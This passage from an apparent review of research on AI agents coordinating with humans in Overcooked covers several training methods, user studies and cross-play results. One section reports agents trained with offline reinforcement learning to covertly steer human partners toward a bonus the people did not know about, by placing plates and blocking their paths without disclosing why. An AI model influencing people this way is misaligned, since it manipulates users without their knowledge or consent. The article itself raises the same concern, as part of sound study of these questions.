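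Sarkar and colleagues tested CoMeDi with 25 people in Coordination Ring. It averaged 3.68, compared with 2.08 for self-play and 2.48 for a version without the protection against sabotage. People averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, slightly but significantly lower than with CoMeDi (p = .045). The study didn't include FCP. Twenty of the 25 people played most like the first convention, which ordinary self-play had discovered. Nobody followed a single convention throughout, so the extra conventions may have helped mainly by preparing the agent for moments when people departed from their usual pattern.

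Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, vary the partners by penalizing them for getting close to certain situations, such as a cook standing in a particular spot. The partner has to find another way to make soup, so different penalties lead to different routines. As training goes on, the method avoids penalizing situations the task requires, such as picking up a plate. In a study with 40 people, the resulting agent scored highest in all five original kitchens and had the fewest collisions per delivery.

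Kang and colleagues' method scored 168 in cross-play on Counter Circuit, compared with 107 for FCP and 83 for the maximum entropy method. Yu and colleagues had found that the maximum entropy method did better than FCP, though with different test partners. The size of Kang and colleagues' lead is uncertain because they tuned their own method separately for each environment and trained FCP for only 30 million steps, compared with a billion in the original study.

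Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, argue that variety isn't enough. An agent that has learned to tolerate every partner may settle for a safe, mediocre routine when the team could do better. Their method, influence-based team steering, first trains a pool of teams, with a bonus for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. A separate network then learns to recognize which team in the pool the current play most resembles. If p(m) is the estimated probability that it resembles team m, and S(m) is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the current play is

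Q = Σₘ p(m) S(m)

The final agent gets a bonus whenever Q rises over the next few steps, so it learns to move the team toward routines that have worked well.

Sheng and Paleja tested the agent with 30 people, 20 of whom played in pairs with an AI as the third cook. In a long kitchen where soup requires a chain of handovers, one person and the agent scored 251.4, compared with 217.0 for the maximum entropy method (p = .039). With two people, the agent did significantly better than both comparison methods in a three-cook version of Forced Coordination. Sheng and Paleja reported no significant advantage over both methods in the other four combinations of kitchen and team size. With ten people or ten pairs per comparison, the study could easily have missed smaller differences. The game also advanced only after everyone had chosen an action, which removed the usual time pressure.

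### Agents that change how people play

Most of these methods prepare an agent to adapt to whatever its partner does, but an agent can also try to change its partner's behavior. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) returned to human data to train agents to do this in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Offline reinforcement learning estimates the long-term value of each action from recorded games, without practice in the game.

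In one kitchen, the researchers doubled the team's points if the human delivered the soup, and in another, if the soup contained only tomatoes. *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*, in Science News Explores, reports that the human partners didn't know about these bonuses. In the first kitchen, the agent learned to leave a plate on the counter near its partner, who then dropped an onion and used the plate to serve the soup.

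No one in the recordings had done this on purpose, but some players had put down a plate they'd picked up by mistake, and others had picked up a plate that happened to be nearby. The algorithm learned that a plate near the partner often leads to a delivery, which raised the estimated value of putting one there. In tests with ten people, the agent beat FCP and the other methods. It scored about 220 points with the delivery bonus, roughly 50% more than the next best method, and about 165 with the tomato bonus, roughly double the others.

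In another experiment, Hong and colleagues added a network that infers the partner's current strategy from recent moves. The agent blocked a partner heading for the onions, and went back to its own work once the partner turned to tomatoes. To check that the higher scores came from changing the partner's behavior, the researchers also paired their agents with a program that always picked up onions, whatever the agents did. All the agents scored about the same with this partner.

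The people in these experiments played sensibly by the rules they knew. The agent could improve the team's score because it had information they lacked, and it never told them what it knew. Hong and colleagues warn that the same ability does harm if the agent has the wrong objective, and point to recommender systems that lead people to waste time on social media.

Micah Carroll, who wasn't involved in the study, told Science News Explores that blocking someone's path to help the team score may be fine in a video game, but an AI that blocked people's access to other places or to information could be dangerous, even if it was trying to help. Carroll added that researchers don't yet have good ways for people to tell an AI which kinds of influence they accept. For example, a person might be happy for an AI to argue for a strategy, but not to force them to follow it.

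## Is the hard part coordination, or unfamiliar situations?

Carroll and colleagues offered another possible explanation for their result. Practicing with a clone may have helped by putting the agent in more varied situations, whether or not the clone played like a person. Later experiments suggest that unfamiliar situations cause much of the trouble AI agents have working together in the original kitchens. Nobody has tested this explanation as directly with human partners.

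The 2019 team thought unfamiliar situations were unlikely to explain the agents' trouble with the human proxy. Population-based training should make agents more robust, yet agents trained that way had the same trouble. Planners also did badly with the proxy, even though a planner can work out its next move from any situation, so none is unfamiliar to it. The evidence from population-based training is weak because the population was small. The planners are better evidence that a wrong expectation about a partner is enough to hurt performance.

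Carroll and colleagues still acknowledged that reinforcement learning across a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance. They proposed training a single agent to work in arbitrary layouts. A habit like always using the top pot doesn't help in a kitchen whose only pot is on the left. The agent might therefore have to learn more general ways of coordinating, perhaps the same ones people use, and self-play might then be good enough.

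### Unit tests for cooks

Carroll also worked on a way to measure how agents handle rare situations. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where programmers check that a program gives the right output in specific awkward cases. Each test puts the agent in a situation where the right response is obvious, and there are ten kinds in three groups:

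- **Situations:** for example, a finished soup is sitting on a counter, and the agent should deliver it.
- **Partners:** for example, the agent is blocking its partner's path and should move.
- **Partners the agent has to remember:** for example, its partner has stopped playing, and the agent should take over the partner's jobs.

The researchers ran the tests in four new kitchens, and no trained agent scored above 65%. A hand-written planner scored 86% on the tests of situations and 95% on the tests of partners, so the tests weren't unreasonably hard.

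They then tried starting training games from moments in recorded human games instead of from the usual opening position. This raised the scores on almost all the tests, but the agents' average game score with 20 simulated humans stayed the same or fell. So agents can get better at unusual situations without becoming better partners on average, at least when their partners rarely cause those situations.

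One finding fits well with the idea that unfamiliar situations are the hard part. Agents that practiced with a hand-designed model of human reasoning handled unusual situations better than agents that practiced with a clone, but this advantage disappeared when both groups trained from varied starting points. Knott and colleagues suspected that the designed partner had helped only by exposing agents to situations that the varied starting points also covered. They also said that real robustness would probably require varied layouts.

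### Starting self-play from other agents' games

In 2025, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues tested the explanation on self-play agents in *OvercookedV2*. They illustrated the idea with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons, numbered from 0. If she presses button a, bulb 2a lights up for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. Bob sees only which bulb is lit and has to name the animal.

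Bob never needs an agreement with Alice, because even bulbs always mean "cat" and odd bulbs always mean "dog". Self-play agents still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned about only the few bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with everyone. Bob needed only more varied practice to fix what looked like a clash of conventions. In the lever game described earlier, by contrast, no amount of practice helps two strangers know which of nine identical levers to choose.

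To find out whether coordination or unfamiliar situations make Overcooked-AI hard, the researchers trained ten self-play agents with different random seeds. At ten points during training, they had every agent play with every other and saved every tenth state of those games. Each agent then continued training with copies of itself, but started its games from randomly chosen saved states. This method, called state augmentation, used the same total amount of training as ordinary self-play.

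| Layout | Ordinary self-play: own partner | Ordinary self-play: cross-play | With saved states: own partner | With saved states: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Ordinary self-play agents already worked well with partners they hadn't trained with in two kitchens. In the other three, some pairs failed completely, and state augmentation eliminated those failures. Gessler and colleagues concluded that the game is hard mostly because of unfamiliar states, which makes the game "not suitable" for testing zero-shot coordination.

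That conclusion is convincing for Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, where there is almost no room for improvement, and for Forced Coordination. It is less convincing for Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where the gap between playing with one's own partner and with a stranger was still 71 points (down from 118) and 44 points (down from 104), respectively. The remaining gaps could come from real conventions, such as which way to walk around the ring, or from situations that the saved states missed.

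The agents also weren't fully independent. All ten trained on the same collection of states and were then tested with one another. No two agents trained together, but a saved state can show where another agent left its onions or which way it was walking. The strict definition of zero-shot coordination rules out training on recordings of future partners. Testing the agents with partners from outside the group would have avoided this problem.

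The experiment had no human partners either, and cross-play poorly predicts how well agents work with people. In Cramped Room, self-play agents' scores barely dropped when they were paired with agents from other training runs, but in the 2019 user study, people did worse there with a self-play agent than with the agent trained with a human model. Gessler and colleagues say the original game was still a challenging test of ad hoc teamwork, where partners differ more in skill and strategy. Their criticism therefore applies to papers that rely on cross-play in these five kitchens, and much less to studies with people.

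### A kitchen with hidden recipes

OvercookedV2 is a proposed replacement for Overcooked-AI. Each cook sees only nearby tiles (up to two away in the experiments), and there are several ingredients. A display shows which recipe to cook, but a cook has to be close to read it. The cooks also start in random positions. Without some randomness, a pair could memorize a fixed sequence of moves, and it wouldn't matter what they could see.

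In the Grounded Coordination Simple layout, one cook can see a display showing the recipe, and the other has to make the soup. There are two recipes, each using three units of a single ingredient. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. The cook who knows the recipe can press a button that reveals it to the other, but each press deducts points.

Self-play agents get around this by inventing a code, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. Pairs that trained together score 154 on average, but agents paired with a partner from another training run average −55. A cook who ignored its partner and alternated between the two recipes would average about 0, which is better than misunderstanding a partner's code.

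Two other types of layout have no button. In the Test-Time Protocol kitchens, the cooks get a signal after a correct delivery, so strangers have to work out a code by trial and error during the game. In the Demo Cook kitchens, there is no signal either, and one cook has to infer the recipe from what the other puts in the pot. The table shows average cross-play scores.

| Layout | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-Play | FCP |
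|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol Simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol Wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Self-play agents scored about 145 to 194 with their own partners, so every method did badly by comparison. State augmentation was no longer enough, although it more than tripled the self-play score in Demo Cook Simple, so unfamiliar states evidently still matter there. FCP had the best average in four kitchens, but it scored only 22 to 95 even when paired with itself, and its pool came from 8 self-play agents, not the 32 used in the original FCP study. Scores also varied so much between pairs that small differences in the table mean little.

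Other-Play is the method that Hu and colleagues proposed along with the lever game. It trains an agent by self-play, but relabels parts of the game at random for each player, in ways that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the two players' relabelings, training maximizes the average of

J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂))

over all the relabelings. In the lever game, this shuffles the nine identical levers separately for each player. Two players who both choose "lever 3" now usually pull different ones, so the 0.9 lever, which keeps its label, earns more.

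In OvercookedV2, the researchers swapped the two ingredients at random for each cook. A code such as "standing on the left means ingredient A" then fails in training, because the partner may see A as B. But some arbitrary codes still work after any swap. For example, a cook can signal by putting out either the ingredient to use or the one to avoid, so separate training runs could learn opposite codes. Designers also have to know in advance which parts of the game are interchangeable, and in Overcooked this depends on the layout.

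Removing arbitrary choices also doesn't tell agents what to choose instead. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) use a game in which two players must pick the same card out of five. Other-Play stops a pair from learning "always pick green" but gives them no other way to agree. Their method also gives each agent a map of where in the scene its partner's neural network is focusing, and the agent learns to focus on the same objects. This method had the highest cross-play score of those they compared in Demo Cook Simple, the only OvercookedV2 layout they tried. A human partner has no such map to share, so the method would need a substitute, such as eye tracking, to work with people.

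### Self-play in billions of kitchens

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment much like the one Carroll and colleagues had proposed. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), uses ordinary self-play in a new, randomly generated kitchen every game. Training maximizes the agent's average score with a copy of itself across these kitchens.

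The generator takes the walls of one of the five original layouts, places the pots, onions, dishes and serving areas at random, and sometimes rotates the result. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. The researchers held out the five originals for testing and trained each agent for 3 billion steps.

A simpler game shows why this might help. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points for standing on different green squares. On a fixed grid, self-play agents learn rules such as "I go up and you go down", which fail when two agents with the same rule meet. Such rules stop working when the squares and starting positions change every game. An agent trained on these changing grids scored 0.931 with strangers on the original grid, which it had never seen, compared with 0.955 for a perfect partner.

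The researchers then recruited 80 people, half for Counter Circuit and half for Coordination Ring. Each person played with several agents in random order and rated each on seven questions. The CEC agent outscored FCP (p < .001), even though FCP had trained in the test kitchen and CEC hadn't. But the kitchens weren't completely new to CEC, because it had practiced in others with the same walls.

CEC scored lower than Efficient End-to-End Training (E3T), which also trained in the test kitchen. E3T is a form of self-play in which the partner's behavior is half random, and the agent learns to predict its partner's actions. A partner who makes random moves leads the agent into a wide range of situations, as changing the kitchen does, so the success of both methods is consistent with the rival explanation. Neither method uses human data.

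E3T delivered the most soups, but people rated CEC the most adaptable, most enjoyable and least frustrating partner. The difference between the two was statistically significant for a version of CEC that had some extra training in the test kitchen (p < .01). CEC also collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that getting out of people's way loses an agent some points, and that an agent that adapts to a person with a poor strategy will score poorly too.

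Agents trained in only one kitchen did much worse when the kitchen changed. FCP and E3T scored zero in all 100 newly generated kitchens. Kang and colleagues point out that CEC requires designers to be able to modify the environment. That is easy in a grid of tiles but harder in a real kitchen.

### Conventions that survive a change of kitchen

Jha and colleagues also tried varying the partners by combining CEC with E3T's half-random partners, but the average cross-play score in the original kitchens fell from 130.51 to 28.21. The combination learned much more slowly, and they thought it would need a larger network and longer training.

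Zhang and colleagues got it to work in 2026 with Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). They first trained several CEC agents and saved copies at early, middle and late stages, as FCP does. A new agent then practiced with these frozen copies in generated kitchens. It also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires guessing what its partner will do. Without this task, its cross-play scores were clearly lower.

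In a study with 73 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, CECP scored significantly higher than CEC, FCP and three other methods that vary the partners. This time the ratings matched the scores, and people found CECP more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way than the other methods. The study didn't include E3T, so it isn't clear whether CECP or E3T would score higher with people.

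Zhang and colleagues also tested whether varied environments are enough by themselves. In their foraging game, two agents have to reach one of two goals and stay there together. They trained CEC agents with the goals in many places, then tested them with the goals in new places. The agents did well with their usual partners but much worse with partners from other training runs, scoring about half as much as CECP.

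The new goal positions can't explain that drop, because the agents handled them well with familiar partners. Conflicting conventions are a more likely cause. One pair might always go to the higher goal and another to the one farther left. Both rules work wherever the goals are, so a pair never has to give up its rule when the goals move, but the two rules often lead to different goals. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a new partner can also move in unfamiliar ways.

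The same thing happens in Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues trained their CEC agents in a huge number of kitchens, but when the agents were put in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring with an onion, some still preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise.

Kang and colleagues found a larger clash of conventions in a game where every agent can see everything. Four agents start in the middle of a five-by-five grid and have to reach four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Self-play teams scored 990 together but 77 when the researchers mixed agents from different runs. FCP raised the mixed-team score to 236. Kang and colleagues' own state-blocking method reached 957 without changing the grid.
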